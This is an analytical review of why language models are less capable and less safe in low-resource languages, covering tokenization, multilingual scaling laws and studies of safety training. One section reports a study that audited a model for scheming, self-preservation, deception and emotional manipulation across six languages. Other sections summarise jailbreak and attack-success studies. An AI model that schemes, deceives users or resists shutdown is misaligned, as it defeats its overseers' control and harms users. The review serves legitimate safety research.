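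Token counts can also overstate how much text a language has. If a tokenizer uses three tokens per word in one language and 1.5 in English, a billion tokens contain half as many words in that language as in English. Token counts also often include repeats, because developers may train on a small collection several times. A model could process ten billion tokens in a language from only one billion tokens of distinct text.

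### Whether some languages are harder to learn

Measuring the amount of text properly can change the explanation for a gap between languages. Models usually do worse in agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which add a separate piece to a word for each grammatical meaning, than in fusional languages, which tend to pack several meanings into one word ending. Some researchers have blamed the grammar.

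In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) first confirmed that models do perform worse for these languages. One of their three tests used 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. The gap remained when they controlled for the number of training tokens. They then tested three explanations for it.

Tokenizers found the boundaries between meaningful parts of words more often in agglutinative languages (66.3% of the time) than in fusional ones (53.3%), which is evidence against the first explanation, that they cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. The second explanation was that tokenization is less efficient in agglutinative languages. Agglutinative texts did take 3.5% more tokens, but the number of tokens did not predict how well the models performed. A measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary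 explained only a small part of the gap.

The third explanation was that equal token counts hide unequal amounts of content. To test it, Arnett and Bergen used a newer set of single-language models, whose developers had scaled the training text by byte premium. Average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant. (The paper reports p = 0.077, but its test statistic of 1.18 implies about 0.24.)

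They conclude that neither type of language is inherently harder to learn. This is plausible, but perplexity was still 8% higher in agglutinative languages, and that difference may be real even though it wasn't statistically significant. The developers of the newer models had also scaled the text used to build each tokenizer, so better tokenizers might partly explain the better result.

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider research and similarly argues that gaps come mostly from design choices and rarely from the languages themselves. Tokenizers break up some languages more than others, the same number of bytes or tokens holds more content in some languages than in others, and very different languages interfere with each other when they share a model's parameters. Gaps tend to shrink when researchers correct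 for these factors. For instance, splitting words at meaningful boundaries narrows the gap for languages with rich grammar, and converting a rare script into a common one can improve performance.

Most of this evidence concerns prediction and ordinary tasks, not refusals, and Shani and colleagues warn that the standard datasets may underrepresent languages with very little text. But if their broader argument is right, developers could fix part of what looks like a shortage of text without collecting more.

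### Why tokenization and data volume are hard to separate

*The Token Tax* could not separate the effects of tokenization and data volume in its study of African languages, because the way developers build tokenizers links the two. A common method starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pairs. A language with little text contributes few frequent pairs, so its words stay split into small pieces. Little text therefore leads to both poor tokenization and less training on the language.

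The relationship between tokens per word and accuracy also varied widely in strength. Of the study's 50 regressions, 24 were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correcting for multiple tests. Each extra token per word was associated with a drop of 18.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics questions, but only 0.2 points for DeepSeek R1 on questions about global facts.

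One comparison in the data suggests that later training can change the size of a gap even when the pretraining text and tokenizer are the same. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, so they share both. V3 was 34.4 points less accurate in the African languages than in English, while R1, which reasons at length before answering, was 22.9 points less accurate.

*The Token Tax* also estimates that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training, because models compare every token with every other. This estimate is probably too high, because developers usually train on segments of a fixed length. Doubling the tokens then roughly doubles the number of segments and the cost.

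Changing the tokenizer while keeping the text fixed is a better way to isolate the effect of tokenization. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained models on one language at a time, some with a tokenizer built for that language and others with one shared by many languages. Models with the shared tokenizer needed more computing power to reach the same loss (the error in predicting text). The increase was largest for English. Tokenization therefore has an effect of its own, but a shared tokenizer does not necessarily hurt low-resource languages most.

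### A scaling law for language families

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. They show more precisely what text contributes, because researchers choose how much of each language goes into the training mixture.

An influential early version came from He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*. They trained over 100 models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 23 languages. Languages can help each other, which makes it hard to study one alone, so they grouped the languages into five families. Their formula for the loss in family i is:

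loss(i) = (E + A / N^α + B / D^β) × p^(−γ)

N is the number of parameters, D is the total number of training tokens, and p is the family's share of those tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated for each family. The part in brackets is the loss of a model trained only on that family, and the last factor raises it when the family's share is below 100%.

The formula assumes that the shares of other language families make no difference to a family's loss. To check this, He and colleagues fixed the share of Romance languages and varied the balance of Germanic and Slavic text. The Romance loss barely changed. When they split the Indic languages between two groups, more text in one group lowered the loss in the other, so whole families seem to be a sensible unit.

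The constant γ determines what happens when a family's share doubles. The loss is multiplied by 2^(−γ), whatever the size of the model or the total amount of data:

| Family | γ | Fall in loss when the share doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 0.068 | 4.6% |
| Romance | 0.080 | 5.4% |
| Slavic | 0.094 | 6.3% |
| Sino-Tibetan (Chinese only) | 0.109 | 7.3% |
| Indic | 0.131 | 8.7% |

When the total number of training tokens is fixed, giving one language family more text leaves less for the others. In one test with the smallest models, He and colleagues compared sampling in proportion to available text with a mixture chosen to balance the families. The second mixture raised the Indic share from 7.9% to 29.8%, and the Indic loss fell by about 14%. It reduced the Germanic share from 28.1% to 12.7%, and the Germanic loss rose by about 5%.

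These results are a poor guide for low-resource languages because the researchers estimated γ from shares of 25% or more, while many languages make up less than 0.1% of web text. The formula also implies, oddly, that a language family with a small share would have a higher loss even with unlimited data and an unlimited model, although it would then have unlimited text of its own.

### ATLAS and help from other languages

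Longpre and colleagues studied individual languages. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using text in over 400 languages and measuring loss in 48. Their formula replaces the total amount of data with "effective data" for the language:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / (effective data)^β

effective data = S(own text) + sum of τ × S(text in each of three partner languages) + τ(other) × S(all other text)

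The partners are the languages that most often appear alongside the target language in the training mixtures. Each weight τ is an estimate of how much a token in another language is worth compared with one in the target language. The function S discounts repeated text. Up to one pass through the available text, it simply counts tokens. If U is the number of distinct tokens and D the number the model trains on, then beyond one pass:

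S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

Repetition loses its value faster when λ is larger. If λ were 0.5, for example, going from one pass over the text to two would add 79% to the effective data, but going from four passes to eight would add only 15%.

Suppose, for example, that a model trains on 100 billion tokens, of which 1 billion are in language L, 10 billion are in a partner language with a weight of 0.2, and 89 billion are in other languages with a weight of 0.02. The effective data for L is 1 + 2 + 1.78 = 4.78 billion tokens. If L's share doubles and the 89 billion tokens fall to 88 billion, the effective data becomes 2 + 2 + 1.76 = 5.76 billion tokens. This is an increase of only about 20%, because most of the effective data for L comes from text in other languages. The increase would be even smaller if the extra billion tokens in L were repeats.

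New text helps more, especially in languages that have little of it. Longpre and colleagues published formulas fitted to models trained on one language at a time. The table uses them to estimate the effect of doubling the distinct text for a 2-billion-parameter model that trains on all of it once.

| Language | Distinct tokens in the collection | Estimated fall in loss from doubling them |
|---|---|---|
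| English | 2.8 trillion | 1% |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 4% |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 10% |
| Swahili | 770 million | 14% |

The Swahili estimate is rough, since the fitted formula implies that a large enough model with enough text could predict Swahili perfectly. But the pattern makes sense, because English already has so much text that more of it hardly helps a model of this size, while another 770 million tokens of Swahili could improve a Swahili model considerably.

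To measure how much languages help each other, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another. If the mixed model needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, the second language neither helps nor hurts. They measured this directly for 80 pairs and estimated it for the rest of a 38-by-38 grid. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison. Languages with the same script helped each other more, or interfered less, than languages with different scripts. Help was often one-sided, so a language that benefits from English may not help English in return.

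These effects count against the assumption that only a language family's own share matters. Longpre and colleagues tested how well each formula predicted losses for language mixtures it had not been fitted to. The formula from He and colleagues explained 70% of the variation and ATLAS explained 82%. Without its terms for partner languages, ATLAS explained only 66%. The comparison is a little unfair to the older formula, which was meant for language families rather than single languages.

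Other languages also compete for a model's limited capacity. To measure this cost, the ATLAS team trained models on 4 to 50 languages in equal shares and fitted another formula, in which K is the number of languages and D is the number of tokens in the target language:

loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

L is the loss that would remain with unlimited capacity and text. If a developer quadruples the number of languages without enlarging the model, the capacity term grows by 16%. The data term shrinks by 5% if each language keeps the same number of tokens, because text in one language also improves the model in others. If the total number of tokens stays fixed instead, each language has a quarter as many, and the data term grows too.

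The most compute-efficient way to add these languages without raising the loss is to make the model 1.4 times as large and train it on 2.74 times as many tokens in total. This takes about 3.8 times as much compute, but each language needs 32% fewer tokens than before. The calculation ignores repeated text and assumes that every language has an equal share of the training data, so it does not describe a typical commercial model trained on a lot of English and very little Yoruba. Larger models also had less interference between languages, although this alone does not show whether gaps shrink as training compute grows.

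The main lesson from ATLAS for explaining a gap is that a language's own text is only part of the data component. Two languages with equally little text can have quite different losses if only one has a close relative with a lot of text.

### Whether the amount of text predicts safety

None of these formulas predicts safety. A lower loss in Swahili could make a model better at recognising harmful requests or better at answering them.

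In the older safety tests, models were not always less safe in languages with less text. In MultiJail, ChatGPT was much less safe in Bengali than in Swahili or Javanese, although the sampling rates in ATLAS imply that Bengali has more web text than either. Perhaps ChatGPT understood Bengali better and so could give more coherent harmful answers.

In July 2026, Truong and colleagues looked for a link between the amount of text in a language and a model's safety in that language. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. They used Petri, an automated testing tool in which one model, the auditor, holds a long conversation with the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores each type of behaviour from 1 (absent) to 10.

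The researchers translated the auditor's instructions into six languages and averaged the scores for five types of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Chinese | English | Spanish | Arabic | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1.89 | 1.61 | 2.56 | 2.61 | 2.28 | 2.83 |
| Self-preservation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.40 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 4.40 |
| Self-serving bias | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 2.83 | 1.58 | 2.67 |
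| Deceiving the user | 2.03 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.59 |
| Encouraging delusions | 3.11 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 4.06 | 4.17 | 3.33 |
| Average | 2.06 | 2.08 | 2.63 | 2.64 | 2.65 | 3.16 |

The average for the last four languages was 34.2% higher than for English and Chinese. Truong and colleagues conclude that the model schemes more in languages that make up less of its pretraining text.

Much of the difference comes from the self-preservation category. Without it, the scores in the four languages are only about 18% higher. The self-preservation averages are all multiples of 0.2 once rounded, which suggests they may come from as few as five conversations per language. Arabic had the lowest possible self-preservation score, the same as English and Chinese, although the study groups it with the languages that have less text.

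The percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1. If we count from 1 instead of 0, the scores in the four languages are 66% higher, although the difference is still about 0.7 points. Some of the behaviours are also not really scheming. For example, a model that encourages a user's delusions may just be too agreeable.

The evidence on text is weaker still. The researchers inferred the languages' shares of the training data partly from a report about a related model, whose data was 80% Chinese and English, and they could not rank the other four languages by share. They therefore compared two groups of languages, and that comparison cannot show that scheming rises steadily as text becomes scarcer. None of the languages was low-resource by the usual standards, and Spanish is in the top class of Joshi and colleagues' ranking.

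The study reports a statistically significant difference (p = 0.039), but its test shuffled the 30 scores in the table as if they were independent. The five scores from each language are likely to be related. Shuffling whole languages would have given only 15 ways to choose two of the six as the high-resource pair, so the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/15, or about 0.067, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

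Safety training could also explain the pattern. If Alibaba concentrated its safety examples on English and Chinese, the model would behave more safely in those languages even if it had seen equal amounts of text in all six languages. Translation and judging may matter too. Language teachers checked ten translations, but only for Chinese and Spanish, and the study used a single judge.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found a more specific link between pretraining text and safety. In their work on bias and toxicity, the effects of English fine-tuning carried over less to languages with little pretraining text.

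Comparing a model before and after further pretraining on multilingual text would test the effect of data more directly. Researchers could also use models such as BLOOM and EuroLLM, whose developers have published how much of the training data is in each language. Truong and colleagues ruled these models out because they cannot process conversations as long as Petri requires, but the models could handle the single prompts used in most refusal tests.

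## General capability: what explains differences in skill between languages

A model's general capability in a language is how well it understands and uses that language on ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. Capability depends on the amount of training text in the language, but also on the tokenizer, what the model learns from related languages, and later training. Differences in capability could therefore explain part of a safety gap that differences in the amount of text don't.

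### How researchers measure capability

Researchers usually measure capability with parallel benchmarks, which contain the same questions in every language. One of them, Belebele, has 900 reading questions in 122 language versions and is used in *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025). Global-MMLU has parallel questions on school and professional subjects. Each question in these benchmarks has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. A model that scores 85% in English and 30% in another language is therefore only slightly better than guessing in the second language.

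Results also depend on how researchers test the models. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of models in 101 languages, using pairs of sentences in which one contains a grammatical error. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct sentence a higher probability 79.2% of the time. When they asked it directly which sentence was correct, it was right only 57.3% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

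They also found that post-training, which includes safety training, lowers accuracy on this test. For the largest model in each family, average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.3%. The fall was smallest in the languages with the least text, from 65.3% to 62.5%, but accuracy there was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. Those languages lost 18% of their accuracy above guessing, compared with 7% for the seven languages with the most text. The test format may explain part of this, because the post-trained models saw each sentence as a chat message and the base models saw it as plain text. Still, a base model's score may overstate how well the finished assistant knows a language, so it's safer to measure capability and safety on the same version of the model.

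### Two opposite effects on safety

Low capability can make a model less safe, because the model may not notice that a request is harmful. It can also make a model look safer, because the model may be unable to write a useful answer to a harmful request. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, reports many such useless answers and calls them "incidental non-assistance".

If both effects are present, the unsafe rate can rise and then fall as capability grows. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever it is able to write a useful one and does not refuse:

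| Capability | Able to write a useful answer | Refuses | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| High | 100% | 95% | 5% |

A straight line fitted to these three unsafe rates would be almost flat, so a linear decomposition would attribute almost none of the variation to capability, even though capability is the only factor that varies in the example.

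Nawal and colleagues let models open a web page that helped with a harmful request, and the results show signs of both effects. The table covers the answers that models gave after opening the page. The lower-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The last two columns are estimates from an automated check of a sample of answers.

| Models | Language | Requests understood | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unusable answers |
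|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | English | 99.0% | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 87.8% | 58.4% | 26.4% | 14.7% |
| | Lower-resource | 32.0% | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| Four closed models | English | 99.8% | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% |
| | Chinese and Hindi | 98.3% | 67.2% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| | Lower-resource | 87.6% | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% |

The small models gave more unusable answers in the languages they understood poorly, but they did not refuse more often. The closed models, which included versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, refused much less often outside English and gave more harmful answers.

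Poor comprehension explains little of the increase in harmful responses from the closed models. They understood almost every request in Chinese and Hindi, yet their share of harmful responses was about 21 percentage points higher than in English. In the lower-resource languages, excluding copyright requests, this share rose from 47.8% to 67.1% for requests the models understood and from 42.7% to 70.7% for requests they did not, so misunderstanding may have added several points.

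A model that can summarise a request may still miss that it is harmful. It may also detect the harm and still not refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages even though their internal activity distinguishes these requests from harmless ones.

### The DEPART study

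*DEPART* is the most detailed attempt to explain why models are more capable in some languages than in others. Its researchers, mostly at Microsoft Research India, tested seven open models with about 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. Nine benchmarks cover "understanding" in 63 languages, mostly with multiple-choice knowledge questions, and six cover mathematical and common-sense reasoning in 62 languages.

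On every benchmark, the seven models tended to score high in the same languages and low in the same ones, which suggests that the differences between languages were not just noise. Average scores also rose with each step up the Joshi classes, from 43% in class 1 to 68% in class 5 on understanding, and from 38% to 71% on reasoning.

They then built a statistical model in three stages. The first stage treats each score as a sum:

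score = overall average + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise

The language effect is how far a language's scores are above or below average, after adjusting for the models and benchmarks used. Its standard deviation, which measures how much languages typically differ, was 7.8 percentage points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning.

The second stage adds facts about each language: its Joshi class, script and family, and its distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. These predict part of the language effect, so less of it is left over. The researchers measured the improvement with this formula, where SD is the standard deviation of the language effect:

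share explained = 1 − (SD after adding the features)² / (SD before)²

The third stage adds the number of tokens per word and the similarity between the model's internal representations of the language and of English. Both measurements depend on the model as well as the language. Each layer of a model represents text as long lists of numbers. To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model the same professionally translated sentences in English and the other language, and recorded these numbers at the middle layer. They then calculated centered kernel alignment, a score that is high if sentences that are close together in the model's English representations are also close together in the other language.

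| | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SD of language effect before adding features | 7.8 points | 8.8 points |
| SD after adding features | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of variance explained | 79% | 92% |
| 90% interval | 57% to 93% | 73% to 99% |
| Accuracy gain per standard deviation of similarity to English | 6.5 points | 9.4 points |
| 90% interval | 5.1 to 7.9 points | 7.4 to 11.6 points |

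Putting the rounded standard deviations into the formula gives 80% and 94%. The reported shares differ slightly, probably because they are averages over many plausible values of both standard deviations.

The shares of variance explained make the improvement look larger than the change in points does, because the formula squares the standard deviations. Explaining 79% of the variance on understanding still leaves languages typically 3.5 points away from their predicted score, which is 45% of the original standard deviation of 7.8 points.

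Similarity to English was the only numerical predictor with a clearly positive effect in both groups of benchmarks. It does not contribute to the 79% and 92% figures, which come from the second stage. The study's discussion mistakenly lists it among the features that explain them.

The average effect of tokens per word was unclear, partly because it differed between models. On reasoning, the effect associated with a one-standard-deviation increase varied by about 6 points between models, so poor tokenization seems to hurt some models much more than others.

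Some variation remained even after the third stage:

| Source of remaining variation | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Particular model and benchmark | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Particular model and language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Particular benchmark and language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Differences between models in the effect of tokens per word | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Language | 1.5% | 1.4% |
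| Noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

The 1.5% and 1.4% for language leave out what the predictors had already explained, so they do not show that language hardly matters.

The 7% to 9% for particular models and languages corresponds to typical deviations of 4.4 and 5.3 points. The researchers say these deviations almost certainly come from decisions about pretraining data, such as how much of each language to include. That is plausible, but the researchers could not see the data, and differences in post-training could produce the same pattern.

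### Whether the predictors are causes

The 79% and 92% do not show that a lack of data causes most of the differences in capability, because languages with little text also tend to differ from English in script, family and grammar. Any of these features can therefore help predict a low score, even if another one is responsible. Together the features predicted scores well, but most of their individual effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

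The effects of script and language family are especially hard to estimate because some groups are very small, with about 18 scripts and 19 families among the 63 languages in the understanding benchmarks. If only one language uses a script, researchers cannot separate the script's effect from that of anything else unusual about the language.

This problem was extreme when the researchers applied the same method to translation and summarisation in 12 Indian languages, where nine of the ten scripts were each used by only one language. Adding the features raised the standard deviation of the language effect from 1.4 to 30.4 points, which puts the share explained far below zero. They left that share out of their main results.

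They also trained a model based on decision trees to predict scores for held-out languages. Its average error was 4.0 points on understanding and 6.9 on reasoning, and similarity to English was again the most useful language-related predictor. But they held out each language from only one benchmark at a time, so the model could still learn from that language's scores on other benchmarks. This is therefore a weak test of whether the features can predict scores for an entirely new language.

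Similarity to English is even harder to interpret, because it results from training. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) describes earlier work that increased similarity by adding translated text to the training data, but sometimes lost information specific to a language or culture. Training text may therefore improve accuracy partly by increasing similarity, in which case controlling for similarity would hide part of the effect of text. In *DEPART*, an increase of one standard deviation in Joshi class was associated with a 5.7-point gain on reasoning without the third-stage predictors, and a 3.7-point gain with them. On understanding, the gain fell from 3.8 to 2.2 points.

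The best evidence that similarity matters causally comes from an experiment by Ravisankar and colleagues. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. While the model processed the question in the other language, they replaced some of its internal activity at one layer with activity from the English version. As a control, they used activity from an unrelated English question whose correct answer had the same letter. Copying from the matching question corrected more answers than the control did, mainly at certain middle layers.

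This shows that the model could answer the question once it had the English representation. However, that representation contains everything the model worked out from reading the question in English, so the experiment may show that understanding the question helps. That would be less surprising than if being closer to English helped. The experiment also doesn't show what in the training data made the representations differ.

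Training models to represent different languages more similarly has had mixed results. *AlignX* (2025) reports that doing so reduced performance gaps between languages. But Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that gains in similarity did not reliably predict gains in accuracy. They trained a small model, XLM-R, to align four pairs of languages and then taught it two tasks in English. When they retrained the whole model on each task, accuracy in other languages changed by between −4 and +4 points compared with an unaligned model. When they trained only the last layer, the changes ranged from −20 to +15 points, depending mostly on the alignment method. XLM-R is much smaller than current chatbots and has a different design, and its similarity scores rose only slightly, so a larger increase in a modern model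 might have more consistent benefits.

*DEPART* calls its coefficients correlational and says that causal claims would require controlled training experiments, yet it also describes similarity to English as a "lever". The 6.5 and 9.4 points help predict which existing models will do well in a language, but a developer who raises similarity by one standard deviation might not gain that much.

### Variation across languages and a gap between two

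A factor that explains much of the variation across 63 languages may not explain the gap between two of them. Similarly, schooling might explain much of the variation in wages among all workers, but it explains none of the gap between men and women if both groups have the same average schooling and get the same return from it.

The share of variance a factor explains also doesn't show whether skill rises or falls with that factor, and it doesn't compare languages with a reference language. It also depends on which languages are in the study. Adding many languages with almost no text would increase the variation in skill, and probably the share that Joshi class explains, without changing the gap between English and Yoruba.

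The *DEPART* figures allow a rough estimate of how well its predictors would explain a gap in one model. On reasoning, the typical leftover deviation is 1.8 points for a language and 5.3 for a particular model and language. If these deviations are independent, the unexplained part of a gap between two languages has a standard deviation of:

√2 × √(1.8² + 5.3²) = 7.9 points

The same calculation gives 6.7 points for understanding. If a model is 25 points less accurate in Yoruba than in English, the predictors probably account for most of the gap, but they might account for none of a 7-point gap.

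### Whether more capable languages are safer

Unlike *DEPART*, which did not measure safety, *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared capability and safety directly. It tested ten leading models in ten languages, each paired with one country, such as Korean with South Korea. For each country, it used 450 attack prompts about local harms, such as housing fraud that exploits South Korea's system of large rental deposits. It also gave the models the same 500 Global-MMLU questions in every language.

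Across the 100 combinations of model and language, Global-MMLU accuracy and attack success had a correlation of −0.47, so higher capability went with greater safety. Choi and colleagues then removed each model's average and each language's average to test whether a model is unusually safe in the languages where it is unusually accurate. The remaining correlation was −0.03. Models that do well on Global-MMLU tend to be safer overall, but this may be because their developers also invest more in safety.

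English accounts for most of the correlation between a language's accuracy and its attack success rate. If we average over the ten models, the correlation is about −0.43. Without English, which has both the highest accuracy and the lowest attack success rate, it is only about −0.05.

This is evidence against capability as a major cause of the safety gaps between these ten languages. It is only weak evidence about low-resource languages, because average accuracy ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English. The prompts also differed by country, so the United Arab Emirates might have had the highest attack success rate, 57.0%, because its prompts were harder to refuse rather than because they were in Arabic.

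Choi and colleagues found a wider range of capability among 27 models built for particular countries. CroissantLLM, a small French model, scored 21.6% on Global-MMLU, no better than guessing. Attacks succeeded on it only 8.0% of the time, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Across the 27 models, the attack success rate and the share of irrelevant or incoherent answers had a correlation of −0.81. The correlation is partly automatic, since an irrelevant or incoherent answer cannot also count as a successful attack, but it fits the idea that some models may appear safe because they are less capable.

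Two models can be similarly capable but differ greatly in safety. General capability can't explain why attacks in Korean succeeded 90.0% of the time on A.X-K1 but 45.3% of the time on GPT-5.4, because the two models had similar Korean scores on Global-MMLU (82.4% for A.X-K1 and 84.6% for GPT-5.4).

Nawal and colleagues measured how well models understood the harmful requests themselves, in languages with much less text. Among six open models, the share of requests a model understood in a language correlated at +0.42 with its rate of harmful answers. Among four closed models, the correlation was −0.39, although that could be due to chance (p = 0.083). Combining the two groups could therefore hide a real relationship in each.

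### Adding capability to a safety decomposition

Understanding and writing can affect safety in opposite directions, so a safety decomposition needs a separate score for each. Researchers could measure understanding with the comprehension rate on the harmful prompts. They could measure writing by giving the model harmless requests of similar difficulty in the same language and recording how often its answers are relevant and useful.

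On the harmless prompts in *TukaBench*, models gave more off-target answers in African languages than in English, but refusal rates showed no clear difference. A rise in useless answers to harmful prompts in these languages is therefore at least partly a capability problem. Without harmless prompts for comparison, safety tests mix the effects of capability and safety training. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test with images and text, acknowledges that its results reflect both.

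The decomposition should also allow for an unsafe rate that rises and then falls as capability increases, which requires enough prompts at each capability level in both languages.

Finally, the safety test has to be hard enough to reveal a gap. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores of 1.00 both in English and across four languages, so there was no gap to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across the four languages. The second score includes English, so the model averaged about 0.49 in the other three, and that gap of about 0.16 is large enough to study.

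## Safety training: comparing models before and after it

The most direct way to measure the alignment component of a safety gap is to test the same model before and after safety training. Both versions learned from the same pretraining text, so any systematic difference between them comes from the later training. If the unsafe rate falls less in language L than in English, the training widens the gap:

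gap added by training = gap after − gap before = fall in English − fall in L

Suppose safety training lowers the unsafe rate from 80% to 2% in English and from 82% to 20% in another language, L. The gap grows from 2 to 18 points, so 16 of the 18 points appeared with the training. This calculation doesn't explain why the training helped less in L. Perhaps few of the safety examples were in L, or the model had learned too little L in pretraining to benefit from them.

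### Llama 2 before and after training

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) published the best-known comparison of this kind in *The Language Barrier*. They tested the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, and the chat model Meta built from it. They tested both in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

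They machine-translated harmful English prompts into each language and translated the answers back. GPT-4 then classified each answer as harmful, harmless (a refusal) or irrelevant. Their harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant answers:

harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ (harmful answers + refusals)

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 | 0.18 |
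| Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 | 0.87 |
| Change | −41.8 | −23.4 | +18.4 | +0.69 |

Of the final 21.4-point gap, 3.0 points existed before the later training and 18.4 points (86%) appeared with it. On the log-odds scale, 79% of the gap appeared with training. The paper gives the high-resource reduction as 44.8 points instead of 41.8, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4%.

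The contrast is even sharper with English alone as the reference. The base model's harmful rate in English was 86%, 5.6 points above the low-resource average. In the chat model, the English rate fell to 30%, 27.0 points below the low-resource average. The improvement varied widely between individual languages. The harmful rate fell by 40 points in Hausa, more than in Chinese or French, but by only 13 points in Igbo.

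Meta also taught the chat model to follow instructions, so the 18.4 points don't measure the effect of safety training alone. Meta did not publish which languages its safety examples were in, so the comparison can't show whether any were in the low-resource languages.

### The effect of irrelevant answers

The base model gave relevant answers to only 33.0% of the prompts in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones. For the chat model, the figures were 90.8% and 36.8%. Combining these with the harmful rates gives the share of all answers that were harmful:

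| Share of all answers | Base, high-resource | Base, low-resource | Chat, high-resource | Chat, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 25% | 20% | 32% | 21% |
| Refusals | 8% | 5% | 58% | 16% |
| Irrelevant | 67% | 75% | 9% | 63% |

By this measure, the chat model was about 11 points safer in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and Meta's training made the model more harmful in high-resource languages. Both results come from how rarely a model gave a relevant answer. Refusals, which show the effect of training more clearly, rose by about 51 points in high-resource languages and 11 points in low-resource ones.

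The later training therefore helped much less in the low-resource languages, partly because the chat model still could not respond sensibly to most prompts in them. The gap between its refusal rates in high- and low-resource languages reflects both capability and safety training.

The choice of measure matters less for a more capable model. Shen and colleagues also tested GPT-4, whose harmful rate averaged 30% in nine low-resource languages and under 1% in nine high-resource ones. About 74% of its low-resource answers were relevant, so counting all answers instead of only the relevant ones would lower the 30% to about 22%, which is still far above the high-resource rate.

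### The argument that the cause lies in pretraining

Shen and colleagues argue that the Llama 2 gap originates in pretraining, although most of it appeared with later training. Their main evidence comes from training the base model themselves on HH-RLHF, an English dataset from Anthropic that pairs better and worse answers. They translated the dataset into the other nine languages and trained on a balanced mix of all ten, and also on one language at a time.

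| Training | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning in ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Fine-tuning in English only | 65.6% | 81.6% | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning in Kamba only | 74.8% | 81.0% | 6.2 |

A gap between languages appeared even when all of them had equal safety data, so a shortage of safety examples cannot fully explain it. Fine-tuning on English alone halved the rate of harmful responses in English, from 86% to 43%, but fine-tuning on Kamba alone left the rate in Kamba almost unchanged (74% before, 75% after). Shen and colleagues infer that pretraining included too little text in the low-resource languages for safety examples to work.

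The reward model had the same problem. It scored the better of two answers higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where guessing would get 50%. Reinforcement learning in the low-resource languages therefore rewarded answers more or less at random.

This argument is plausible, but the experiment cannot easily separate the effect of a model knowing little Kamba from the effect of training it on examples in bad Kamba. A fairly small translation model, NLLB-1.3B, produced both the training examples and the test prompts, and it translated the answers back into English. The examples may therefore have been worse in some languages than in others, even though each language had the same number. Most answers in low-resource languages were also irrelevant even after training (72% after fine-tuning in ten languages), so the harmful rates describe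 only a minority of answers.

Meta's chat model started from the same base model, but its harmful rate in low-resource languages fell by 23.4 points, compared with 9.8 points for the balanced fine-tuning. This is evidence that pretraining does not set a strict limit, and that better or more extensive later training can lower the rate further.

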